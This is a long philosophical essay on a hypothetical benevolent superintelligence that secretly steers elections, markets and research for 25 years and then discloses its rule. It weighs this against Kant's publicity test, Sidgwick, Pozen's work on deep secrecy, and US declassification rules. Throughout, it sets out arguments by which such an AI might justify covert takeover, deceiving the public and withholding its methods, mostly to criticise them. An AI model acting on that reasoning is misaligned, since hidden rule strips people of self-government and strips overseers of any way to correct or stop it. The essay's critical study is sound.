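# Delayed disclosure and retrospective justification of covert rule by superintelligence

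## A hidden guardian that plans to reveal itself

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. Much of the writing on superintelligence is about what it might do if it were hostile or indifferent to people. A smaller part is about a well-meaning superintelligence that rules people, possibly in secret. A hidden guardian is a superintelligence that secretly steers human affairs for people's good.

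Secret power over people is hard to defend, but one natural defence is that the secrecy is temporary. Governments routinely use this defence when they classify documents and release them decades later. A hidden guardian could do the same through delayed disclosure, which means keeping an exercise of power secret while planning to reveal it later. The guardian could also hope, as governments sometimes do, that people who learn the truth will be glad of what it did.

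### The running case

Suppose a superintelligence begins to steer the world in secret, without commanding an army or issuing orders. It influences elections by changing which stories reach which voters, markets by timing its trades, and research by helping some projects and making others fail. Over the years it prevents a pandemic and a nuclear war, and nobody notices. From its first day it intends to disclose everything after 25 years, including its mistakes, and then ask the public to judge what it did.

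In this scenario, the guardian hides because it expects people to fight it, or to fight each other for control of it, during years when such a fight could be fatal. It expects that danger to have passed by year 25. The scenario also assumes that the guardian is sincere and mostly good at the job, because one that lied about its motives or made things worse would be easy to condemn, and we would learn very little from the case.

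The plan can go wrong even if the guardian is sincere. Nobody outside the guardian authorised the secrecy, and nobody can make it reveal itself on the planned date. The guardian also writes the record that people will later read. By the day of the revelation, voters as old as 25 will have spent their whole lives in a world the guardian arranged.

### Hidden guardians in AI writing and fiction

The best-known hidden guardian in AI writing is the "protector god" described by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) in *Life 3.0*. It is nearly all-knowing and all-powerful, and it intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own lives. Tegmark suggested that a protector god in the 1930s could have secretly given Hitler a fatal stroke. It could avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck, or give someone the idea for a useful invention while they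 slept. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of the book's twelve possible futures, listed it alongside a "benevolent dictator", an AI that rules openly and with most people's approval. Both want human happiness. In Tegmark's account, the dictator meets basic needs such as food and safety flawlessly, while the protector god cares more that people feel their lives have meaning, which requires it to stay hidden.

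A protector god would let some preventable suffering and death happen in order to stay hidden. Tegmark compared this to Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers knew in advance of German submarine attacks on Allied convoys but acted on only a fraction of the warnings, because acting on all of them would have revealed that they had broken the German codes. The protector god might also hold back human technology so that its own stayed too advanced for anyone to detect. In the running case, the record that people open in year 25 will presumably include disasters that the guardian foresaw and allowed in order to keep its secret.

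Tegmark's scenario includes no later revelation, and its AI might even go from being known to being hidden. He suggested that the scenario could grow out of an earlier one in the book, in which a group called the Omegas cede control to their AI, Prometheus, which eventually hides and erases people's knowledge that it exists.

An older version is "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). It is set in 2052, when supercomputers called the Machines run the world economy so well that famine and unemployment have disappeared (Deseret News, 2026). Then small things go wrong. A canal in Mexico falls two months behind, a mercury mine loses output, and a steel company produces too much. Stephen Byerley, who coordinates the world government, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike the Machines and, he thinks, disobey their instructions.

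Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, argues instead that the mishaps are deliberate. Every act of disobedience becomes data for the next problem, so a Machine can work out how far a given executive will stray and adjust its instructions by that amount. The executive disobeys and still takes the best course. On Calvin's account, the Machines have concluded that their own destruction would do humanity great harm, so they are removing their opponents from positions of influence as gently as they can. This is why, for example, the engineer on the canal loses his post and the mining company its mine.

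The public in Asimov's story knows that the Machines exist and follows their advice, but it does not know how far their control extends, and the Machines do not plan to reveal it. When Byerley asked a Machine about the mishaps, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this to mean that an explanation exists but would make people unhappy and wound their pride. She adds that the Machines may be moving humanity, "preferably without telling us", towards a kind of society that people would now resist. Byerley objects that she is guessing, and the story does not confirm her guess.

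I suspect neither author left the revelation out by accident.

Neither book has its guardian reveal itself, probably because the reason for hiding has no obvious end. Asimov's Machines keep quiet because the knowledge itself would do harm, and Tegmark's protector god hides because people are happier believing that they run their own lives. People who learned in year 25 that a machine was behind their triumphs could be as hurt as they would have been in year one. A planned revelation makes more sense when secrecy protects an operation that will end, as it did at Bletchley Park. The running case therefore has its guardian hide because of a temporary danger.

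Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953) depicts a scheduled revelation, though the rulers are aliens. The Overlords take charge of the Earth openly but will not let anyone see them. Under pressure from a resistance movement, they announce that they will show themselves in fifty years. According to LitCharts' study guide to the novel, this works because the promise calms people now, and by the time it falls due they will have grown used to being ruled. Stormgren, the official who deals with the Overlords on humanity's behalf, will not live to see the day. Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* (2013), a commentary on the novel, puts the appearance about fifty-five years after the Overlords arrive. By then, LitCharts notes, the generation that remembered freedom has died. The day before the appearance, people also discover that all but one of the ships over the great cities had been illusions.

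### Deep and shallow secrets

Clarke's humans knew that the Overlords were hiding something and when they would reveal it. In the running case people know neither. *Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), gave the standard terms for this difference, which he took from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is deep if the people it is kept from don't know it exists, and shallow if they know it exists but not what it is. An employee who has heard that her boss held a closed meeting about her work faces a shallow secret, and she can ask what happened there. If she didn't know about the meeting, the secret would be deep and she wouldn't know to ask.

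Pozen treated a secret's depth as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn of it. The secret of what Clarke's Overlords look like is shallow. Asimov's case is in the middle, since the Machines are public and at least one person has guessed the rest. The protector god's secret is a little less deep than it first looks, because Tegmark had the god hide well enough that "many humans even doubt its existence", which implies that others suspect it. In the running case, the secret is about as deep as a secret can be for 25 years. Even the promise to disclose is secret, so unlike the Overlords' announcement, it cannot reassure anyone.

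Depth matters because, in Pozen's account of Scheppele, the target of a perfectly deep secret can neither defend herself beforehand nor retaliate afterwards. A revelation in year 25 might restore the chance to respond afterwards but not the chance to object beforehand, and anyone who dies before then gets neither.

Pozen gives the surprise birthday party as an example of a deep secret that isn't sinister. As in the running case, someone arranges another person's affairs behind her back, for her benefit, and means to tell her. Few people think the host does wrong. But the party lasts only an evening, the host has no power over whether she complains, and all the guests know the secret, whereas no one else knows the guardian's.

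### Kant's test and Sidgwick's reply

The classic philosophical objection to secret rule comes from Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Under Kant's publicity test, an action affecting the rights of others is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity. A maxim is the principle someone acts on, including what they propose to do, in what kind of situation, and for what purpose. The guardian's maxim might be, "When people will be safer under secret control than under open control, control them in secret and tell them later."

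The test applies to that principle and leaves room for secrecy about particular acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test is also hypothetical. One asks whether the maxim could survive being public, and nobody has to publish it. A maxim that fails is unjust, but one that passes is not necessarily just. One of Kant's examples is a large state that intends to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If it announced the principle, small states would unite against it and other powers would dispute its claim to the land. Kant took the need for silence as a sign that the principle was unjust.

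Henry Sidgwick came close to the opposite view in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. As a utilitarian, he held that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. He noticed that some acts do good only while they stay rare. Public approval of celibacy does not make it too common, because approving of it does not take away people's wish to have children. But if everyone came to think that lying was legitimate, the feeling that restrains people from lying would weaken. So an occasional lie might do good on balance while a public defence of it did harm. Sidgwick concluded that it could be right to do something "with comparative secrecy" that would be wrong to do openly.

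Sidgwick also argued that if people generally believed secrecy can make an act right, they would abuse the idea, so that opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret". This would hide both the act and the doctrine that permits it. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called the result "conspiratorial utilitarianism". Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Sidgwick still has defenders. *Secrecy in consequentialism* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010) argues that anyone who judges acts by their results must accept that secrecy sometimes makes the difference between a right act and a wrong one.

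Sidgwick was more cautious than his critics' labels suggest. He called his conclusions paradoxical and thought the cases must be rare, since a conscientious person could hardly ever be sure that breaking a useful rule would do no harm overall. He also warned that concealment tends to make the person who conceals less truthful.

A superintelligence might be able to predict the effects of its secrecy far better than any Victorian moralist could, and nobody can imitate it, which removes the worry about lying becoming common. But the warning about truthfulness applies more strongly, because the guardian will ask people to believe its account of what it did after successfully deceiving them for 25 years.

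### Why delay looks like a compromise

A compromise between Kant and Sidgwick seems possible. Sidgwick's reasons for secrecy depend on circumstances, and he expected his "perplexities and paradoxes" to vanish in a community of enlightened utilitarians. If circumstances change, the secrecy can end, and Kant's followers would then get actual, full openness. Real institutions already work in a similar way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a state with good reasons to withhold information can declassify it later rather than withhold it forever.

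The compromise raises problems for both Sidgwick's view and Kant's. For Sidgwick, the guardian's disclosure would reveal its doctrine as well as its actions. Everybody would then know that a benevolent machine may think it right to rule them in secret, and they would have reason to wonder whether another was doing so. This might even make covert rule unworkable in a later emergency. For Kant, openness in year 25 may not be the kind that his test concerns, because people in year one knew nothing of the principle that governed them.

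The plan also has a gap, because a guardian could reveal its rule without ending it, or end it without revealing it. Suppose it publishes the whole record but keeps running the markets. People would then know who governs them but might have no way to stop it. Clarke's Overlords did roughly this. Or suppose that in year 25 the guardian destroys every trace of its work and shuts itself down. People would get their institutions back without learning that they had lost them, and the guardian could no longer be questioned.

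In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a somewhat superhuman AI, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, that would keep dangerous technology in check while humanity works out what it wants. This "AI Nanny" would have a built-in mandate to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Tegmark remarked that the protector god resembles Goertzel's Nanny, except that the god hides.

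Goertzel's proposal sets a date for the guardian to step down but none for it to reveal itself. In the running case, the guardian will reveal itself in year 25, but nothing in the plan so far obliges it to step down. If it is still in power when people vote, it can influence the election, which makes the public's verdict less reliable.

### Two questions about the year of disclosure

The plan raises two separate questions. The first is whether later accountability, in which the guardian must explain its past conduct to people who can question it and impose consequences, can meet the demand for publicity. This includes whether people must at least know the rules about what may stay secret (second-order publicity), even if they do not know the secrets. The second is whether retrospective approval, which those affected give after the act, can justify the guardian's rule.

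Accountability is different from public approval, though a grateful public can seem to settle both. The guardian might answer every question honestly and accept whatever penalty people chose, and still find that most of them condemned what it did. Or it might release a short list of the catastrophes it had prevented and be widely praised by people who never saw the rest of its record.

Sidgwick held that it may be best for one person to do a certain act and for everyone else to blame that person for it. If so, neither public condemnation nor public approval in year 25 would show whether the guardian had acted rightly. Williams's critical theory principle gives a different reason to distrust approval. It holds that acceptance of a power's justification does not count if that power produced the acceptance. The publicity question arises earlier, because the guardian has to choose secrecy on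 its first day, 25 years before anyone can approve.

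## Whether a promise of later disclosure meets the publicity test

The guardian chooses secrecy on its first day, and Kant's publicity test applies to the principle behind that choice. But one choice can fall under several principles, and a promise of disclosure makes it easy to pick a flattering one.

### Three wordings of the guardian's principle

The guardian in the running case could describe the same 25 years of conduct in three ways. It could say "I rule in secret" or "I rule in secret for 25 years, and then I tell." Or it could fall back on a statement that sounds more like a law, "A ruler may use some powers secretly if it reveals them later."

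"I rule in secret" fails the publicity test immediately, because once the guardian announced it, the rule would no longer be secret and people would start looking for whoever had announced it.

Adding a date looks like an improvement, since the guardian now offers the openness that Kant wanted. But suppose it publishes the whole sentence in year one. People then learn that something governs them, which is what it meant to keep from them until the danger had passed. It expects them to fight, and the promise of an explanation in year 25 gives them little reason not to. (Clarke's Overlords did calm people by naming a date, but they had already taken charge in the open and nobody could dislodge them.)

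If the publicity test is to rule anything out, it has to concern publicity at the time of acting, while other people can still respond. One might reply that the dated principle passes because it can be announced in year 25, when the danger is over and disclosure spoils nothing. But most successful wrongs can survive publicity once they are finished. Kant's large state could also explain why it annexes small neighbours once it had annexed one and no alliance could reverse the result.

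The more general maxim "A ruler may use some powers secretly if it reveals them later" passes the test, because many states publish rules like this and their secret services still work. The same conduct by the guardian therefore fails under the two specific descriptions and passes under the general one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on David Luban, treats this as a general weakness of Kant's test. The more specifically a maxim is worded, the more likely it is that publishing it would defeat its purpose.

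The Encyclopedia's example is a police raid on the mafia. If the police announced the date, every local mafioso would hide that day. A maxim that includes the date therefore fails the publicity test, yet hardly anyone thinks the raid unjust. The more general maxim "The police may raid criminals without warning" passes easily. Similarly, a public authority may refuse even to confirm that a document exists if explaining why it is withholding the document would reveal what it contains. American lawyers call this a Glomar response. Officials can make the rule for such refusals public even when they can't reveal the reason for a particular one. The guardian meets neither of the Encyclopedia's two additional conditions, that the public has discussed the legitimate grounds for refusal and that procedural checks are in place.

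Very general wordings have the opposite fault, because almost anything passes. Suppose that courts aim at peace, but people accept their rulings more readily if they think the aim is justice. Publicizing this deception would defeat it. But officials could publish the broader principle that they may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another, and the deception could continue. The Encyclopedia suggests that even Sidgwick's doctrine that secrecy should itself stay secret might pass if worded as "any means should be deemed appropriate if they serve the utilitarian ideal".

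Neither Kant nor the Encyclopedia says how general a maxim should be. One reasonable way to decide is to ask whether a general wording leaves out anything people would need to know in order to object. The general rule about raids omits the date, but people can object to unannounced raids without knowing that one is planned for next Tuesday. The guardian's general rule omits the very facts people would object to: that the ruler is a machine nobody appointed, that its powers extend to elections, and that it alone judges when disclosure is safe.

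With its details included, the principle would be something like "A superintelligence that nobody appointed may secretly steer elections, markets and research for 25 years if it thinks open rule would be too dangerous." Publishing this wouldn't reveal that any such machine exists, so the principle is less obviously self-defeating than "I rule in secret". But publication would lead people to check their elections for signs of one. The plan would then survive only if the superintelligence could hide well enough, which is a strange basis for the plan's moral standing.

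### Why a stronger ruler passes more easily

Kant's own examples have the same oddity. He argued that the principle of rebelling against a tyrant fails his test, because a state needs a head with supreme power, and nobody has supreme power over people who openly reserve the right to use force against him. But the head of state can announce that he will punish rebellion with death. Since he has "irresistible power", the announcement doesn't frustrate his purpose.

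As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this result depends on power relations, not on whether a rational public would approve. By the same reasoning, the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims pass the test. The annexation example has the same flaw, because a large state that knows nobody will come to its neighbour's aid can publish its maxim and annex the neighbour anyway.

Suppose people could stop one guardian but not another. The first has to hide its rule, so its principle fails Kant's publicity test. The second would pass, because it could announce that it rules and carry on as before. Passing would not show that its rule was just, since the test can only show that a principle is unjust. But it is hard to see why the objection should disappear as the subjects become more helpless.

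Luban suggested repairing the test so that frustration by publicity is a sign of injustice only if the people who would frustrate the maxim have grounds that are at least partly morally justifiable. The mafioso who hides from the police has no such grounds. Nor do people who reject a doctrine merely because it is complicated or too demanding. People would resist the guardian for mixed reasons. Some governments would want to capture it and use it against their rivals, and some people would panic. But a voter who finds out that a machine has been arranging her elections has a good reason to resist, and on Luban's version this is enough to count against the guardian. The repair also deals with at least part of the problem of the irresistible ruler, since the voter's reason is just as good when resistance is hopeless. Luban's wording has to be stretched somewhat to cover this case, though, because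 it concerns maxims that publicity would frustrate.

The other solution is to treat the public in Kant's test as ideal. "Publicity" could mean that everyone knows the maxim, that everyone also knows that others know it, or that people debate it. The Encyclopedia considers the choice among these meanings less important than the fact that Kant had in mind an ideal and rational public, whose verdict any real public could only approximate. Such a public judges the maxim but doesn't flee, panic or form alliances, so the test becomes whether it could accept the maxim, rather than whether publicity would defeat the maxim's purpose.

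This means the guardian's strength no longer helps its case, because an ideal judge doesn't accept a principle merely because resisting it is useless. But people's actual hostility is no longer enough to defeat its case. Rational judges might agree that, during a few years when an open struggle could kill millions, secret rule is the least bad arrangement for the frightened and quarrelsome people who actually exist.

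The judges would have to accept it as a principle, though, and anyone who believes that a principle's conditions hold can act on it. The running case assumes that the guardian is sincere and mostly good at the job, but a public principle would also license a guardian that was wrongly sure of its own benevolence. The judges could add "only if the guardian really is competent and well-meaning", but somebody then has to decide whether it is, and only the guardian can do that while the secret holds. I think the appeal to an ideal public stops helping here, because it can establish what sort of secrecy would be acceptable but not who should apply that standard.

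### Openness about the rules of secrecy

A more practical way for democracies to settle how much may stay secret is to let citizens choose the rules. In *Democratic Secrecy*, first published in 1999, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2004) complained that most writing on government secrecy neglects the democratic values at stake. He also mentioned that the American government had until recently kept even its criteria for classifying documents secret.

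Thompson began by arguing that democracy can require both openness and secrecy. Citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they don't know about, but some policies that citizens want only work in secret. Officials can't ask for approval of each secret, because asking would reveal it. Thompson compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which holds that measuring one property of a particle limits what can be known about another. As a solution, Thompson proposed second-order publicity about first-order secrecy, in which the details stay secret but citizens know and debate the rules for keeping them secret.

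Thompson and Amy Gutmann had set out the conditions in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). The policy itself must be public, and only its details may be secret. Officials must not hide that they are withholding the details. Citizens decide in advance whether the policy is justified and review the details after officials have carried it out. Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) illustrated this with secret prisons. A government would need citizens' approval to have secret prisons at all, but it would not have to discuss any particular one.

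The guardian's plan includes the review and omits everything before it.

*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) argues that if people can authorise a policy without agreeing with its content, they can also authorise one without knowing its content. A law binds citizens because the right body made it in the right way, and it usually binds even those who think it mistaken. Philosophers call such authority content-independent. People must still know the limits within which officials decide, and they must have some means of checking that officials stay inside them.

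The article restricts this argument to shallow secrets. When a government stamps a file "classified", it tells citizens not to look for the contents, and they can obey or challenge the instruction. With a deep secret, the restriction is itself secret, so nobody can tell citizens about it. The article draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that "what cannot communicate with people cannot have authority over them." On this view, a hidden guardian may have enormous power over people, but it has no authority to keep them from finding out about it, so someone who came across the evidence in year ten and published it would not have disobeyed any valid instruction.

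Sagar doubted that second-order publicity works well even for states. Giving reasons for a secret can compromise it, and in practice the executive, which citizens want to check, judges how much harm an explanation would do. Sagar compared this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. By Sagar's account, American officials had refused for half a century to release even the most general information about the intelligence budget, saying that it might expose sources and methods. If the public reasons for secrecy are this vague, citizens' approval of them does very little to restrain officials.

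In *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, Stirnimann proposed that anyone who decides to conceal something should answer for it to at least one other "pair of eyes" outside the concealing authority. This demand is modest, since it doesn't require telling the public anything. A guardian could meet it in year one by confiding in a panel of retired judges, for example, but the guardian in the running case confides in nobody.

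### Authorisation, use and judgment

Pozen describes democratic secrecy in three stages. At Time One, people decide openly how much transparency to give up and for what purposes. At Time Two, officials act within those rules, and people may have to wait until Time Three to learn what the officials did and judge whether they approve. Pozen sees some tension in this, but no more than in any other law by which a self-governing people binds itself.

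Under delayed disclosure, the guardian has a Time Two that lasts 25 years and a Time Three at the end of it, but no Time One. A fuller record or a longer debate at Time Three can't make up for that, because the people at Time Three are still judging conduct that nobody allowed.

People arguably had a kind of notice, since they know that AI systems rank their news and trade shares and can hardly be astonished that one of those systems had an aim in doing so. Hardly any secret is deep if it is described generally enough. An employee who knows that her boss sometimes assesses people's work can't be completely surprised to learn of a closed meeting about hers. Pozen calls this the problem of specification, and it closely resembles the difficulty with Kant's maxims.

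Pozen has no formula for the right level of description but thinks that notice and social expectations help. During the Second World War, the American government carried out radiation experiments on human subjects. The public knew that the country was at war and that commanders would keep some tactics secret, but it had no reason to expect the government to test a new technology on people. The open declaration of war therefore did little to make the experiments a less deep secret. Likewise, knowing that software recommends news stories doesn't prepare anyone to learn that the guardian, a single intelligence, has been choosing their governments.

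Each of the four dimensions in Pozen's account explains part of why depth matters. The number of people who know matters because each may leak or drop a hint, and outsiders can pool the hints. Pozen's recurring example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If a newspaper reports that the government is considering covert action against some unnamed leader, thousands of readers can start listing likely targets.

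The kinds of people who know a secret can matter more than the number. Intelligence officers from one agency tend to have similar training and a similar outlook. If a few Justice Department lawyers are also told, they may well object and try to have the plot called off, because their main job is to enforce the law. Telling them makes the secret less deep, even though the public still doesn't know it. A guardian that ran a million copies of itself would have a very large number of secret-keepers, but they would probably all be of the same kind.

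Outsiders know more about a secret if they realise that someone is withholding information, roughly what it is about, and how they might discover it. Second-order rules add to this knowledge to the extent that they give real notice.

The last dimension is time, which a promise of disclosure is meant to address. Pozen argues that it matters whether disclosure comes while people can still influence the decision and, if it doesn't, how late it is. If the public learns of the assassination plot the moment after the prime minister dies, the plot was still a deep secret, since the "veil of secrecy will have been lifted too late." Cutting the guardian's delay from 25 years to ten would make its early interventions somewhat less deep secrets, but people would still learn of them too late to affect them.

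Pozen calls delayed disclosure second best in theory, because the secret-keepers lose other people's advice when they most need it, but he accepts that it may be the best option available in practice. How deep a secret is doesn't depend on whether its keepers chose the right time to disclose it. Even if the guardian is right that year 25 is the best time to disclose its rule, that rule would still have been a deep secret until then.

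The assassination is a single event, but the guardian makes new decisions every day for 25 years. A disclosure in year ten would come too late for the elections of year three but in time for those of year twelve. This gives the guardian a reason to tell people in stages, and Pozen notes that a deep secret can gradually become shallower as more people learn more about it. In the running case, everything comes out at once, after nearly all the decisions have been made, and the main one left is what to do about the guardian.

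### If the rule is known, and if it isn't

A law passed in advance would supply the missing Time One. Suppose that, before any guardian exists, a legislature debates and passes a law allowing a superintelligence to govern in secret for up to 25 years if it then reveals everything. This would authorise the guardian, but it would also make it public knowledge that a guardian might be at work.

Once the rule is public, the guardian is no longer fully hidden. The deep secret becomes a shallow one, which may not be enough for the guardian to do its job. Newspapers would speculate about its role in every close election and every narrowly avoided war. Researchers would build tools to detect it, and candidates would promise to repeal the law. Some governments would try to find and seize the machine, which is the struggle it went into hiding to prevent.

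If the legislature passes no such law, or passes it in secret, the guardian stays hidden and at most a small group has authorised it. Its 25-year rule is then a private resolution. The guardian might treat it as binding, but people can't rely on a limit they have never heard of, and they wouldn't know if the guardian changed 25 years to 50.

The most promising compromise copies the Glomar response. The law authorising a guardian is public, but nobody will confirm or deny that one exists. Undercover policing works in roughly this way. Everybody knows there are undercover officers, but a criminal gang can't tell which of its members is one. If people would tolerate the possibility of secret rule without doing great damage in search of it, this might let some guardians stay hidden and still have genuine, if thin, authorisation.

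But the running case assumes that people would not tolerate it. Thompson recognised that "some policies and processes require obscurity" and that even general openness about them can destroy their effect. Pozen's two examples are the assassination plot and a public health agency that finds a few cases of an unknown virus and says nothing for a time, because it does not yet know how dangerous the virus is and a vague warning could cause panic. In both, any hint invites people to interfere. A guardian in that position can't use the middle course, which is available only to guardians that don't need deep secrecy.

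Pozen thinks that deep secrecy would not be justified even if people knowingly voted for it. In his view, a people that lets a small group pursue policies nobody else can learn about, check or influence has given up governing itself on those matters. He compares this to voting away the right to vote. He also doubts that a statute allowing deep secrets could have limits clear enough to count as law.

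A fixed date partly answers this, because it is a clear limit and people give up less for 25 years than they would permanently. But this answer depends on the date being kept, and during those years voters can't check whether the guardian is respecting any other limit they set. They also couldn't easily withdraw their permission, because the guardian influences the elections in which they would do so. Pozen's comparison seems too strong for a short, narrow emergency power, such as a month of secrecy about one virus, but it fits 25 years of steering elections rather well.

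### Whether people would have agreed

If actual consent is impossible, the guardian can appeal instead to hypothetical consent, the claim that people would have agreed if it had been possible to ask them. Thompson seems to rely on something like this in writing that the policies publicity would ruin "may well be ones to which citizens would consent if they had the opportunity." *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* reads the remark as an implicit appeal to hypothetical consent.

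Pozen accepts this kind of argument for ordinary secrets. An official who has legal authority to act, and good reason to think the public would approve, should not have to abandon a plan that most people would support. He thinks only someone with a very severe view of democratic procedure would condemn her. But he thinks the argument fails for deep secrets, partly because the official can't check whether the public would approve. To find out, she would have to tell more people, which would make the secret shallower.

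Pozen's objection assumes that only disclosure can provide good evidence about public opinion. A superintelligence has a better reply to this than any official, because the assumption may be false for a sufficiently capable guardian. It could read what billions of people write, survey people about imaginary cases, or nudge a film studio into making a drama about a secret benevolent ruler and watch how audiences respond, all without revealing the secret. It might predict the result of a referendum on its own rule to within a percentage point.

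But the guardian hides because it expects people to fight, so it can't easily claim that it also expects them to consent. It could coherently say that most people would consent and a dangerous minority would fight, which would make secrecy a way of protecting the majority's wishes. Or it could say that people would consent if they were calm and well informed. But that consent belongs to an idealised public, and the guardian is again the only one who decides what that public thinks.

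Correctly predicting that people would consent is also different from having their consent. A woman who knows that her neighbour would lend her his car should still ask him when he is at home. The usual excuse for not asking is that the person can't be reached, but the guardian can reach everyone. It has decided that asking would be too dangerous, which may be a good reason to act without their consent.

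Pozen's other reason would apply even to a guardian that never made a wrong prediction. People can agree in advance to secret acts of a kind they roughly understand, such as spying on foreign armies, but Pozen doubts that anyone can rationally agree to acts they will know nothing about. He also thinks that deep secrets damage autonomy while they last. When the prime minister dies, people put it down to chance or to the wrong cause, and their misunderstandings build on one another. Under the guardian, people would misunderstand most of recent history in this way. They would draw lessons from elections and market crashes that were really the guardian's decisions, and plan their lives around those lessons.

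At this point, Pozen argues, defenders of deep secrecy can appeal only to necessity. They can say that officials may sometimes have to violate basic norms of openness for democracy to survive, and that the secret is then a lesser evil. The guardian could honestly make this argument on its first day and again in year 25, but it would be conceding that its rule fails the publicity test and arguing that something else mattered more.

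### The surprise party

The surprise party still looks like a counterexample. Pozen, who credits the suggestion to Jim Wilson, raises it because Scheppele treated deep secrets as presumptively unjust and made no exception for kind ones. If the party is acceptable, perhaps the guardian is doing the same thing on a larger scale.

A surprise party is a less deep secret than it seems, because the custom is well known. Everybody has heard that friends may plan a party behind your back and tell you when you walk in, and publishing this principle has not ended surprise parties. The guest of honour has also had her Time One, since she can tell her friends years ahead if she hates surprises, and a considerate host will then drop the idea. There is no such custom for secret world government, and nobody has had the chance to object to one in advance.

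The host usually knows the guest of honour well, and the other guests, some of whom will have known her longer, can tell the host if the plan is a bad one. The guardian may know more facts about each person than any friend does, but nobody can tell it when it has misjudged them.

The timing also differs. The host reveals the secret at the door, before most of the party has happened. A guest of honor who has had an awful day can go home, having lost only an evening. In Pozen's terms, the disclosure comes while she can still affect the outcome. The guardian's disclosure comes after 25 years of elections, when nobody can leave. A closer match would be a host who secretly chose her friend's career, husband and home town, then threw a party to announce it. Few people would welcome that, even if the choices were good.

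Finally, the guardian's promise is much easier to break than that of someone hosting a surprise party. The host keeps her secret in order to reveal it, whereas the guardian keeps its secret for what it can do in the meantime. By year 25 it has already had the full benefit of hiding, and disclosure can only bring it trouble. People who don't know about the promise can't hold it to the date. Governments face a milder temptation to stay silent, which is one reason some of them put their disclosure dates into law.

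## How states schedule disclosure and expiry

Only the guardian knows when its secrecy is supposed to end, and no one else can end it. Democratic governments also keep secrets and hold exceptional powers, but they have found several ways to limit how long these last. The United States automatically declassifies documents after a set number of years. Legislatures attach sunset clauses to some powers, which then expire on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew them. In some countries, police who tap someone's phone have to tell that person afterwards.

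These limits often fail, and their failures help in judging the guardian's plan. Whether a limit holds depends mostly on who sets the date, who can postpone it, and what anyone can do when officials miss it.

### The American 25-year rule

Presidents have written most of the American rules on classified information. Obama set out the current ones in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). A federal regulation, *What are NARA considerations when implementing automatic declassification?* (2026), still applied the order's 25-year limit in April 2026.

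An official who classifies a document has to choose a date or event that will end its secrecy. If she can't settle on an earlier date, the secrecy lasts ten years, or up to 25 if she thinks the information is sensitive enough. She normally has to mark the document with that date, her name or position, and a short reason for classifying it. She may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment.

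Records of permanent historical value that are still classified lose their classification on December 31 of the 25th year after their creation, "whether or not the records have been reviewed." This rule makes release the default, so someone has to act to keep a record secret past that date.

An agency head can exempt information from the declassification deadline on nine grounds, including that releasing it would expose a human source, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or seriously harm relations with another country. At least a year before the deadline, the agency has to describe the information, explain why it should stay secret, and propose a new date. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several parts of the executive branch, can refuse the exemption or shorten it. The agency head can then appeal to the president, and the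 information stays secret in the meantime.

Exempted records reach another deadline at 50 years. Agencies can routinely keep records classified past it only to protect the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, though they can propose other exceptions in extraordinary cases. Keeping records classified past 75 years requires the Panel's formal approval. Under the order, "No information may remain classified indefinitely", but it sets no date past which the Panel can't extend classification.

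A 2009 executive order ended intelligence agencies' power to veto the Panel's decisions to declassify. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Executive Order* counted this among the order's outstanding features. Members of the public can also ask an agency to review a particular document and appeal to the Panel if the agency refuses. But the Panel doesn't take appeals in the order they arrive, and according to LLRX's *Unlocking History*, most take many years.

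One of the nine exemptions lets an agency withhold information whose release would weaken an intelligence method "currently in use". If the guardian is still steering elections in year 25, its methods are still in use, and by the American standard it would have a defensible reason to withhold the part of its record that people most need to see. The exemption is reasonable for an agency that has to justify it to somebody else, but the guardian would be granting it to itself.

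### What happens when the date arrives

Automatic declassification has been slow from the start. President Clinton's 1995 order gave agencies until April 2000 to deal with their older records. Later orders extended the deadline, eventually to December 31, 2006. At the end of fiscal year 2004, agencies still had an estimated 155 million pages to review before that date, according to the government's *2005 Declassification Report* (2005).

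A backlog of about 400 million pages more than 25 years old built up at the National Archives, largely because documents often contain several agencies' information and each agency wanted to check its own, so records went from office to office. Obama set a December 2013 deadline for clearing the backlog and created the National Declassification Center to coordinate the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Update from the National Declassification Center* reported that after 18 months the Center had finished less than 5 percent of the backlog but still expected to meet the deadline.

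Of the 18 million pages that had gone through review at the Center by then, 92 percent were declassified and released. If the rest of the backlog was similar, most of those pages were waiting for someone to look at them, and very few were waiting because they were dangerous. (The Center may have started with easy ones.)

The proportion was lower across the government. In the 2016 fiscal year, agencies reviewed about 102 million pages and declassified just under 44 million, according to official figures in infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). In the same year, officials made 39,240 original classification decisions and about 55 million derivative ones, in which a new document repeats information already classified. One set of figures counts pages and the other counts decisions, so they can't be subtracted, but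 they suggest that secrets were accumulating faster than reviewers could get through them.

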